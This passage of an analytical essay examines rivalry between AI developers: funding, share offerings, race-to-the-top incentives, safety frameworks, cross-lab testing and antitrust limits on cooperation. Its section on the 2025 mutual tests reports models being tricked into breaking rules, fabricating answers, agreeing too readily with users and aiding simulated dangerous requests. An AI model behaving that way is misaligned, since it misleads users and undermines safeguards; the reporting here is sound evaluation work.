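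In 2015, Musk wanted OpenAI to announce $1 billion in funding "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". In late 2018 he wrote, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." In March 2019, OpenAI created a company that could pay investors a limited return, capped at 100 times their money for the first round. OpenAI said it expected to need many billions of dollars and hadn't been able to raise that much as a non-profit.

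DeepMind already had a wealthy parent company, Google. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) describes this financial backing as the one thing OpenAI and Anthropic are still scrambling for. The two companies have raised money from many of the same investors and, in 2026, hurried to sell shares to the public. OpenAI had told some investors that it might go public as early as September, at a valuation of around $1 trillion. Anthropic announced a confidential filing on 1 June, and OpenAI followed a week later, according to a Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah.

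Three people told Reuters that Altman had clashed with his finance chief, Sarah Friar, over whether OpenAI could be ready so quickly. Altman reportedly told her to figure it out or find bankers and lawyers who could. In public, he said he didn't want to rush the company's debut. Executives at both companies pressed their advisers for information about the other's plans, and some banks that worked for both set up internal barriers to prevent leaks.

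OpenAI and Anthropic even disagreed about how to count revenue. Suppose a customer pays $100 to use Claude through Amazon, and Amazon keeps $30 (an invented share). Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue. OpenAI subtracts what it pays Microsoft from its own revenue, and by that method would count $70. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in April that Anthropic's figures were inflated. Anthropic replied that it follows established accounting practice, because it is the seller and its cloud partners only distribute the product. An analyst told Reuters that the first company to go public could set the standard for reporting revenue. There was less conflict over revenue than over chips because both companies could adopt the same standard, though each wanted the one that made it look better.

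Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 and raised about $81 billion, which the Associated Press called the largest initial public offering ever. Its shares rose 17 per cent that day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. They fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45 per cent above it by 4 December. Whether the offering left less money for its rival OpenAI could be judged only from the terms OpenAI eventually gets.

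Before the offering, the two companies were also cutting prices. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) linked the price war to the companies' need to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sustainable. Lower prices help customers, but they leave a developer with less money for safety work and make it more dependent on investors.

### A contract that one company refused

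In early 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms because it objected to some uses of its models in surveillance and autonomous weapons. It had been the only AI contractor in the Pentagon's most classified settings. OpenAI agreed within hours to do classified work, although Altman had told his staff that the dispute was "an issue for the whole industry" and that OpenAI shared Anthropic's ethical limits, according to Hvylya. The US government barred Anthropic from doing business with the Pentagon, and Anthropic sued.

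This looks much like the situation in the Goma refugee camps, where an aid organisation knew a competitor would take its contract if it stopped work. But Anthropic refused anyway, and not all of the consequences were bad for it. Claude became the most popular app in Apple's app store, according to DT Next's *For OpenAI’s Altman, Anthropic’s Amodei competition getting deeply personal*. Many people deleted ChatGPT, and at least two senior employees left OpenAI, one of them for Anthropic. Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google had signed a letter defending Anthropic, so the rivalry hadn't made all of the companies' staff hostile to each other.

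Anthropic could afford to lose this customer because it had many others, whereas the aid organisations in Goma depended on a few donors. OpenAI wasn't desperate for money either. According to Hvylya, a funding round announced on the same day as its Pentagon deal added $110 billion to its valuation, so its decision is weak evidence that companies accept work their rivals refuse because they need to survive.

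### Whether rivalry hastened releases

Hassabis told Axios in February 2025 that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe (*Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*). ChatGPT is the clearest case of a race changing a release date. Four people told Reuters that OpenAI had at one point considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and ordered his staff to produce one as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, about four months before the date it had considered.

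Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 but held it back to do safety research. OpenAI hurried when it heard that a product existed. Restraint can reassure a rival only if the rival can see it and expects it to last. The episode fits Emery and colleagues' model, in which competitors become less careful when they learn that they are close.

The Reuters report doesn't say OpenAI skipped or shortened any safety test. OpenAI already had the underlying technology and two chat projects under way, so it might have saved time on design and marketing instead. Both companies declined to comment on the rivalry between their chief executives.

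ChatGPT alarmed Google, which reportedly declared a "code red". Three years later, in December 2025, OpenAI declared its own after Google released Gemini 3. Altman told staff to focus on ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation and to delay other products, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declares ‘code red’ to improve ChatGPT* (2025). He also said OpenAI would launch a new model the next week that had beaten Gemini 3 in internal tests, according to Washington Examiner's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman declares ‘code red’ to improve ChatGPT*. A model a week from release must be nearly finished, so the rivalry probably affected OpenAI's priorities more than that model's release date.

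The companies also follow each other into new kinds of products. Around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. OpenAI put more resources into its coding tool, Codex, after Anthropic's Claude Code surged in popularity in late 2025. These moves might fit Girard's idea of imitation, but a company interested only in profit would have made them too.

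In April 2026 Anthropic gave only limited access to its Mythos model, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called this "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026). Altman may have believed this or may have wanted customers to believe it. Either way, a limited release that also attracts publicity is weak evidence of good intentions, because a company that cared only about winning might choose it too.

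Governments, as well as rivals, can affect when a developer releases a model. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners under pressure from the Trump administration. Anthropic had to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after the Commerce Department banned foreign access to them, and restored them only after weeks of talks and some extra cybersecurity safeguards. Neither delay did lasting damage, and Anthropic's record stock offering came less than five months later. A delay may harm a developer much less when a government also delays its main competitors at about the same time.

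### Which cause fits which episode

| Episode | Cause that fits best | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Founding of OpenAI, 2015 | Mistrust of Google | Its founders wanted to be first |
| Quarrel over control, 2017 | Mistrust, through a commitment problem | Musk and Altman both wanted to lead |
| OpenAI's for-profit company, 2019 | Need to survive | A wish to stay level with Google |
| Founding of Anthropic, 2020–21 | Mistrust of OpenAI's leaders | Disputes over power and credit |
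| Early release of ChatGPT, 2022 | Stake in winning | OpenAI was looking for more funding |
| OpenAI's Pentagon deal, 2026 | Stake in winning | A belief that its own safeguards were enough |
| Race to sell shares, 2026 | Need to survive | Each wanted to set the terms for the other |

Mistrust explains why people founded these companies better than it explains what the companies did later. People who distrusted Google or Altman had a reason to start a new lab, but distrust alone doesn't explain why OpenAI would release a chatbot in two weeks. Competition is a better explanation for the hurry, since OpenAI stood to lose attention and customers and had no evidence that Anthropic's chatbot would be dangerous.

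An AI company's need to survive is hard to separate from its wish to win, because the need depends on what the company counts as survival. OpenAI could have remained a small non-profit that studied safety, and under its Charter it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else to succeed. It needed billions of dollars only because its founders thought that an organisation behind the frontier would be irrelevant. A company that believes this sees falling behind as a failure to survive, so both motives lead to the same decisions.

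Anthropic's stock offering could help show whether the company was hurrying because it was short of money or because it wanted to beat OpenAI. If money was the reason, $81 billion should make it more willing to slow down. But Anthropic has committed to spending about eleven times that amount, so it could keep hurrying to pay for its contracts even if it no longer cared about beating OpenAI.

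## How competition for staff and customers can spread safety practices

Competition for researchers and customers has made AI developers hurry, but it might also make them copy each other's precautions. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, describes how it works when his company hires people:

1. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, X, and becomes known for it.
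2. Someone with several job offers chooses Anthropic because of X.
3. Amodei asks the recruit to tell the other companies that X was the reason.
4. Once a few recruits have done so, the other companies become much more interested in X, "almost without fail".

He adds that customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody directs it, and he thinks people underestimate it for that reason. He stresses that this is different from hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

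Amodei bases this claim on his own experience of hiring, and he does not name a practice that was copied or a company that copied one. He also has an interest in the claim, since it implies that Anthropic's success makes the whole industry safer.

### What the process needs

Competition for staff and customers spreads a safety practice only if recruits or customers can see the practice and care about it, and if copying it costs a rival less than losing them. In an example with invented numbers, companies A and B compete for 20 researchers a year who care about practice X. If only one company has X, it hires all 20. If both or neither have it, each hires ten. Each of these researchers is worth $3 million more to a company than the person it would hire instead, and X costs a company $5 million a year. The table shows what A and B gain or lose, in millions of dollars, compared with when neither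 has X.

| | B adopts X | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts X | −5, −5 | 25, −30 |
| A doesn't | −30, 25 | 0, 0 |

Each company does better by adopting X, whatever the other does, but both end up $5 million worse off than if neither had adopted it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, though everyone else benefits because the companies are safer.

If X cost more than $30 million, neither company would adopt it. The result also depends on whether the researchers can tell if B follows X or has only announced it. If they can't, B can hire them by announcing X and spending nothing on it.

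Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms won it customers and a senior OpenAI employee, so some customers and staff care about such decisions, but OpenAI did not do the same.

Amodei admits that the leading company is best placed to get others to adopt safety practices, and that it also speeds up the whole field. He thinks a company in second place can still influence the others, but less strongly.

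### How safety frameworks spread

The best-documented case is the safety framework, a published policy describing how a developer will test its models for catastrophic risks and what it will do about them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to introduce stricter safeguards as its models reached certain levels of capability, and to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

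OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026), which counts this as a success for the race to the top. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write such frameworks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. Four more companies later made the same promise, and twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025 (METR, 2025). Of the other eight, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing, including Mistral and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

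Nine of the twelve frameworks therefore came after companies had made a promise to governments, and that promise explains them at least as well as competition for recruits does. The two earlier imitators are better evidence for the race to the top, but they had other reasons too. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, recounts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had developed the idea with METR and pitched it to companies in 2023. One of his goals was to try out practices that lawmakers could later require. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require large developers to publish frameworks, so a company may need one even if none of its recruits care.

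The frameworks also differ in substance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use rather than catastrophic ones, and that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores.

Companies have also copied at least one practice that takes more work than writing a document. In May 2025, Anthropic began using stronger filters to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it says some other companies have introduced similar ones. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic wouldn't have made its filters so hard to get around without its policy. Teams across the company had to build the filters into products, handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and make sure partners selling the models used them too.

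### What Anthropic changed in 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and dropped the promise to pause. The current version (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused and others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this hasn't happened yet.

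Anthropic now makes three commitments that depend on its competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, which could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons development or AI itself.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
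| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their precautions overall, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These commitments don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a narrow lead makes the leader cut its precautions. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but doesn't promise to. The commitment to match careful competitors applies only if all of them are careful, which becomes less likely as their number grows. Anthropic also acknowledges that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell which situation it is in.

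The last commitment in the table makes the race to the top a rule for Anthropic. It applies only when copying a safety practice takes fairly few resources, which is also when competition for recruits should spread such practices.

Karnofsky, who led the revision, says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. He also thinks the old policy gave people the wrong incentives, because declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level would have forced the company to meet almost impossible security standards or stop, which put pressure on its assessment of the risk. He also doesn't think that stopping alone would have persuaded others to follow. Anthropic introduced its stronger filters because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low, but nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects that a company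 that paused on such evidence would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. A later version let it lower its safeguards whenever a competitor without equivalent ones was about to reach a dangerous level of capability. Williams and Freund disliked the 2026 revision at first but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

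The revision may also make recruits less willing to believe the next promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz treats the revision as a question of trust, because the company had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Someone who joined Anthropic because of that commitment would have encouraged other companies to copy it, only for Anthropic to drop it later.

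### How experts rate the companies

The most recent independent ratings come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 out of 4), and OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) followed, each with a C, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The American company xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. No company got more than a C− on preventing existential catastrophe.

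The grades depend on the judgement of a small panel, whose members chose their own weights, and the institute campaigns for stronger AI safety measures. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades don't reflect anything the companies did after their staff called for pacing in July.

Some of the results fit the race to the top. OpenAI has overtaken Anthropic in risk assessment, partly by working with more outside testers, and Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth. But xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. It had copied the publicly visible practice of publishing a safety framework, but the reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team or any procedure linking dangerous test results to decisions about model releases.

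The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. If enough recruits cared about such promises, one company could have gained by keeping its promise while the others gave theirs up, but apparently none thought the recruits were worth keeping it for. The four companies had also gradually abandoned their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, so companies can follow each other in dropping restrictions as well as adopting them.

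### Whether the "top" is high enough

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic races towards superintelligence so that it can lead the race to the top, which makes its competitors speed up in both races. He thinks this is a bad deal for the world because he considers Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate. A company also doesn't need to be first if it can influence others from second place, as Amodei accepts it can.

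Amodei would answer that a developer has more influence when it is in the lead, and that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it has sometimes done so, but not always. Their deeper disagreement is about the danger. Amodei believes that developers can make the risks very small through the right choices, in which case spreading good practices solves much of the problem. If current practices are nowhere near enough, as Mowshowitz thinks, spreading them achieves little and the lost time matters more.

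The race formula gives a rough estimate of this trade-off. If a newcomer halves the leader's margin, then to keep safety at the same level it would have to spread methods that halve the speed lost to precautions. Something like a filter that barely slows developers could do this, but publishing a framework doesn't reduce the speed lost to precautions.

Mowshowitz also suspects that some recruits praise X because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which gives other companies a false idea of how much recruits care about it. He thinks the effects are usually good anyway. But a company that adopted X because of this false impression might drop it after discovering that few people cared.

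### Should safety-minded people leave?

The race to the top depends on researchers who care about safety and want to work at frontier companies. In autumn 2026, several left. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued that AI companies should be run like nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

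On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, called on others to follow. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects each company's claim that only it would use the technology morally, on the grounds that none of them is prepared to build it safely. He also says he once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. Bengio has an interest in recruiting for an alternative, LawZero, a non-profit he founded that is developing AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

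Bengio concedes that there are real reasons to stay at a company, mainly that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Anthropic's filters are an example of what insiders can achieve, since an outsider couldn't have coordinated so many of the company's teams. Warnings from current employees may also be more persuasive, because they know the company's systems and have something to lose.

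Many who stay also fear that someone less conscientious would replace them. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, reports that former colleagues feel trapped between this fear and the risk of taking part in enormous harm. The worse the replacement would be, the stronger this reason for staying. Suppose a researcher catches ten serious flaws a year. If her replacement would catch eight, the company would miss only two more flaws a year without her, and she could more than make up for that by catching three as an outside assessor. If the replacement would catch only two, she would have to catch more than eight from outside, with much less access. The case for staying is therefore strongest for people with rare skills or unusual influence. Companies would also try hardest to keep these people, who may therefore be able to get changes by threatening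 to leave.

If everyone took Bengio's advice, the race to the top would give companies much less reason to adopt safety practices. In the earlier example, a company would spend up to $30 million on a practice to avoid losing its share of 20 researchers. If 16 of them refused to work for any frontier company, the company would spend at most $6 million to compete for the remaining four. Bengio might accept this, because he doesn't think the companies' safety efforts are working well enough to be worth preserving.

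Resigning can also put pressure on a company if the employee names something it could change. In an essay published the weekend after Coxon resigned, Amodei promised to let outside assessors work inside Anthropic. He may well have written most of it before then, so the timing is only weak evidence that the resignation influenced his promise.

Benton's move to METR might strengthen the race to the top. He left because he thinks nobody will restrain the companies as long as outsiders can't see what happens inside them. If METR can show which companies keep their promises, recruits will be less likely to assume that a company follows a safety practice just because it announced one.

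### Which practices are likely to spread

| Practice | Can outsiders see it? | Cost of copying | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Yes | Low | Twelve companies had done so by the end of 2025 |
| Filtering requests about biological weapons | Partly, by testing the model | Moderate, since filters also block some harmless requests | Some companies have copied it |
| Publishing regular reports on overall risk | Yes, apart from what the company withholds | Moderate | Fairly good |
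| Giving outside assessors an employee's access | Yes, but not how freely they work | Moderate, plus some risk to trade secrets | Uncertain |
| Protecting models from the most capable state hackers | Hardly | Very high | Poor without government help |
| Delaying a powerful model | Yes | Very high in a close race | Poor unless competitors delay too |

The prospects in the last four rows are judgements based on visibility and cost. Security is the clearest example of a valuable practice that competition for staff won't spread. According to a RAND report that Anthropic quotes, protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Few recruits could judge how close a company had come to that level of protection.

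Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have the same access as employees, are harder to predict. Anthropic has begun working with them, and Amodei says that a White House accord recommends similar steps for the whole industry. Karpf expects the arrangement to fail without government enforcement. He argues that bank supervisors work inside banks because the law requires it, whereas an evaluator who is paid a fifth of what the company's employees earn will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. Benton left Anthropic to join an evaluator, but one person's choice doesn't remove the incentive to move the other way. Competing companies could easily copy the practice of giving evaluators desks and access while choosing ones who don't cause trouble, as camp commanders in Bosnia did with prison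 inspectors.

A delay is much harder to fake. Recruits can see a delay like the six-week one Anthropic announced on 30 November (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). But a competitor that matched it would lose sales and lead time, and hiring a few more researchers would rarely make up for that.

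## Promises to assist a rival, shared safety work and competition law

Developers can cooperate without slowing down by testing each other's models, sharing safety methods and warning each other about dangers. OpenAI has also promised to help a rival finish first under some conditions.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter includes a promise to assist a rival, which *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) calls the Assist Clause. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for adequate precautions.

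The Charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI would decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI. The trigger is also ambiguous. Suppose AGI is 80 per cent likely to arrive within two years, and OpenAI and one rival are equally likely to build it first. If "success" means being first, the rival's chance is 40 per cent and OpenAI may keep competing. If it means building AGI at all, the rival's chance could be well above half. The clause is therefore hardest to apply in a close race, which is the most dangerous case in the race models.

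A developer that fully meant the promise would have no stake in winning, because it would value a rival's safe success as much as its own. Even a developer that wants to win could gain from such a promise if it could bind itself to keep it. In one of the earlier examples based on Armstrong and colleagues' model, the follower is 0.2 behind the leader and enmity is 0.4. The leader has to cut its safety to 0.5 to stop the follower from overtaking, but it can take full precautions if it trusts the follower to help.

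| What the follower does | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races, so the leader cuts its precautions | 0.50 | 0.30 | 50% |
| Promises to help and keeps its word | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Promises to help, then overtakes at the last moment | 0.48 | 0.80 | 20% |

The follower has a commitment problem because it doubles its payoff by keeping its word but would get still more by breaking it once the leader has relaxed. But the leader loses very little by trusting the promise here, since betrayal leaves it with 0.48 instead of 0.50. It should take full precautions if it thinks there is more than about a 4 per cent chance that the follower will keep its word. If enmity were 1, the chance would have to exceed 20 per cent.

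A promise from one company raises safety less when there are others in the race. If a third developer is 0.25 behind the leader and has the same enmity, the follower's withdrawal raises the leader's safety only from 0.5 to about 0.63. If the follower also helped actively, and its staff and compute put the leader another 0.1 ahead, the leader's safety would rise to about 0.88. None of the conditional commitments Anthropic made in 2026 is a promise to help a rival in this way.

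Competitors have several reasons to doubt OpenAI's promise. Felstead points out that it has no measurable criteria. Rivals also have no contract to enforce. The promise would be most expensive to keep just when the trigger was met, because by then OpenAI would owe enormous sums for computing and have shareholders who had paid for a chance to win. OpenAI would also have to call a competitor value-aligned at a time when the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic openly distrust each other.

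OpenAI has nevertheless tried to join forces with rivals at least twice. It proposed the joint venture that DeepMind declined. In November 2023, after dismissing Sam Altman, its board approached Dario Amodei about a merger with Anthropic, which he also declined. Neither approach is good evidence about the clause, because OpenAI was short of money the first time and in a leadership crisis the second.

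The clause was still in the Charter when Felstead wrote about it in March 2026, and no agreement based on it has become public. OpenAI could make the clause more believable by naming an outside judge or a published test. For example, the Future of Life Institute's July ratings put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI on safety, though they don't measure how close either company is to AGI.

### Testing each other's models

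In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results in August. Both loosened some of the safeguards around their models so that the tests would work.

OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. But testers could trick the Claude models into breaking their rules more easily than they could trick OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On difficult factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often but also made more things up.

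Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse and were more likely to help simulated users with dangerous requests, including some about biological weapons. Every model except o3 sometimes agreed with users too readily.

These models are all obsolete now, so the exercise matters mainly as a precedent. It shows that two fierce competitors could organise such tests and publish results that were favourable to the other side. In the same month, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests. A commercial quarrel therefore needn't end safety cooperation if the companies keep the two separate.

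Felstead notes that the exercise covered only models already on the market and suggests that the companies may have feared that going further would attract regulators' attention. They may also have wanted to protect their trade secrets. Testing released models can find faults, but too late to prevent the release.

Developers also cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). The Forum has a fund for independent safety research and, since March 2025, a voluntary arrangement for sharing information between companies. Few details of the arrangement are public, so outsiders can't tell whether members give up much by taking part. Felstead thinks a body like this suits general principles, joint statements and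 some exchange of information, whereas two companies working together directly can make binding commitments and share expertise in more depth.

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to such a commitment in 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 summarised the terms in *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. The agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have tested the other's commercial models, but not unreleased ones, and guaranteed not to keep the other's data.

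OpenAI and Anthropic drew up contracts to test each other's AI but abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", according to coverage quoted by Ehsan (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*. Ehsan, who writes for investors, suggests two explanations. Testing might reveal a model's weaknesses and let a rival copy its abilities. It might also create legal liability, because if a company released a model after a rival had warned about it, there would be a written record that the company knew of the danger.

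Liability is the more plausible of these guesses. The deal left out unreleased models, so a tester would have learned only a little more than a paying customer. But a written warning from a tester would be a new record, which a company could avoid by avoiding testing. A rule requiring everyone to take part would remove the advantage of opting out. Either company might equally have lost interest or needed its staff for something else.

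Public cooperation resumed within months. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. He compared this to airlines helping each other with safety. The other two companies didn't immediately comment. Lehane's reported remarks don't describe any particular test or exchange, so they are stronger evidence that the companies were in contact than that their work produced results.

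### What a developer gives away with its safety knowledge

Safety knowledge is easier to share than compute because one lab can use it without leaving less for another. In the earlier example of two careful labs, each has an even chance of winning, and the chance of a safe outcome is 0.9. If Lab A discovers a better safety method, that chance would rise to 0.95 for whichever lab uses it.

If A keeps the method, the average chance of a safe outcome is 0.925, because B might win without it. If A shares the method, the chance is 0.95. Sharing therefore benefits A by 0.025 however much it wants to win, since its odds of winning don't change. If A gave B some of its chips instead, B would be more likely to win and the outcome would be no safer, so A would be worse off unless it didn't care about winning.

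If the method also made A's product better, keeping it would raise A's chance of winning above 50 per cent. Sharing would then pay only if *b*, A's stake in winning, was small enough:

| A's chance of winning if it keeps the method | Sharing pays A if *b* is below |
|---|---|
| 50% | No limit |
| 51% | 2.6 |
| 55% | 0.47 |
| 60% | 0.21 |
| 70% | 0.08 |

In the original example, a lab with a stake of 0.5 would always be careful, but it would still keep a method to itself if that raised its chance of winning to 55 per cent. A developer can therefore be careful with its own models and still be secretive towards its rivals.

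A joint project from 2017 shows how hard it can be to separate safety from capability. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei, wanted AI systems to learn goals that are hard to write down, so they published a way to train a system by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method also helped make ChatGPT popular, which helped start the race that now worries both companies.

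| What a developer shares | How it helps others | What it can give away |
|---|---|---|
| A way to detect deception | They can check their own models | Little, unless it also improves the product |
| A way to make models follow instructions | Their models become easier to control | A better product |
| Reports of accidents and near misses | They can avoid the same mistake | What its unreleased models can do |
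| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | They know what to prepare for | How far ahead it is |
| Access to an unreleased model | They may find faults that it missed | Abilities, weaknesses and answers they could train on |

The last item is especially sensitive because of distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. Ehsan points out that any tester who can query a model can collect the answers needed for this. A promise not to keep data, as in the abandoned deal, would help if the other company could verify it.

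Test results can also make a race more dangerous if competitors learn from them that the race is close, as in Emery and colleagues' model. An outside assessor could reduce this problem by telling each developer about the faults in its own system without telling its rivals how capable the system is.

### Which kinds of cooperation are lawful

Agreements between rivals are suspect under competition law, which Americans call antitrust law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans every agreement "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn some kinds outright, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, without considering justifications. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms.

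Felstead's 2025 paper considers four risks for AI developers: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing markets and sharing commercially sensitive information. The classification below is only a rough guide, because a court would look at the details of each agreement.

| What the developers do | Likely legal position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each publishes safety research or delays a model on its own | Lawful | There is no agreement |
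| They test each other's released models | Very probably lawful | It hardly affects prices or output |
| They write an open safety standard | Usually lawful | It becomes doubtful if it shuts out competitors without good reason |
| They share unreleased models or accident reports | Doubtful | The information may reveal business plans |
| They agree to pause development together | Very doubtful | The agreement restricts output |
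| They fix prices, divide customers or agree not to hire each other's staff | Unlawful | A safety motive is no excuse |

Developers therefore can't end their expensive competition for researchers by agreeing not to recruit each other's staff. Google, Apple and other technology companies had such agreements until the US Justice Department sued them in 2010.

A joint pause is the hardest case. Felstead thinks it might be the most useful form of cooperation, but a court could easily see it as a restriction of output, which the Sherman Act was partly meant to prevent. OpenAI's Assist Clause raises a similar problem. OpenAI would be acting alone if it only stopped competing, but it also promises to help the other project, which would presumably have to consent. That could turn a unilateral decision into an unlawful agreement.

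US courts have rejected the kind of defence developers might make, that competition in AI is dangerous. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an engineers' society defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that low bids would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The court ruled that the Sherman Act assumes competition is good and doesn't let an industry argue otherwise. Developers who relied on race models would be making much the same argument as the engineers. Developers would have a better chance if they could show that joint safety work gave customers a better product.

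Uncertainty about the law can discourage even lawful cooperation. A company that loses a private antitrust case normally pays three times the damage, so an agreement that cost customers $100 million could cost the companies $300 million. Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on safety cooperation in 2024. But OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged tests in 2025 without an exemption, and Lehane said that OpenAI saw no need for a waiver to coordinate on safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller describes several existing routes to joint safety work and argues that companies have more room for it than the debate suggests.

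Amodei had called for an antitrust exemption days before Lehane spoke. The two companies may disagree less than it seems, because Amodei wanted rivals to be able to coordinate a slower pace, while Lehane was talking about safety work in general. Antitrust law is a much bigger obstacle to a coordinated slowdown than to general safety work.

Felstead proposes several ways to make cooperation easier:

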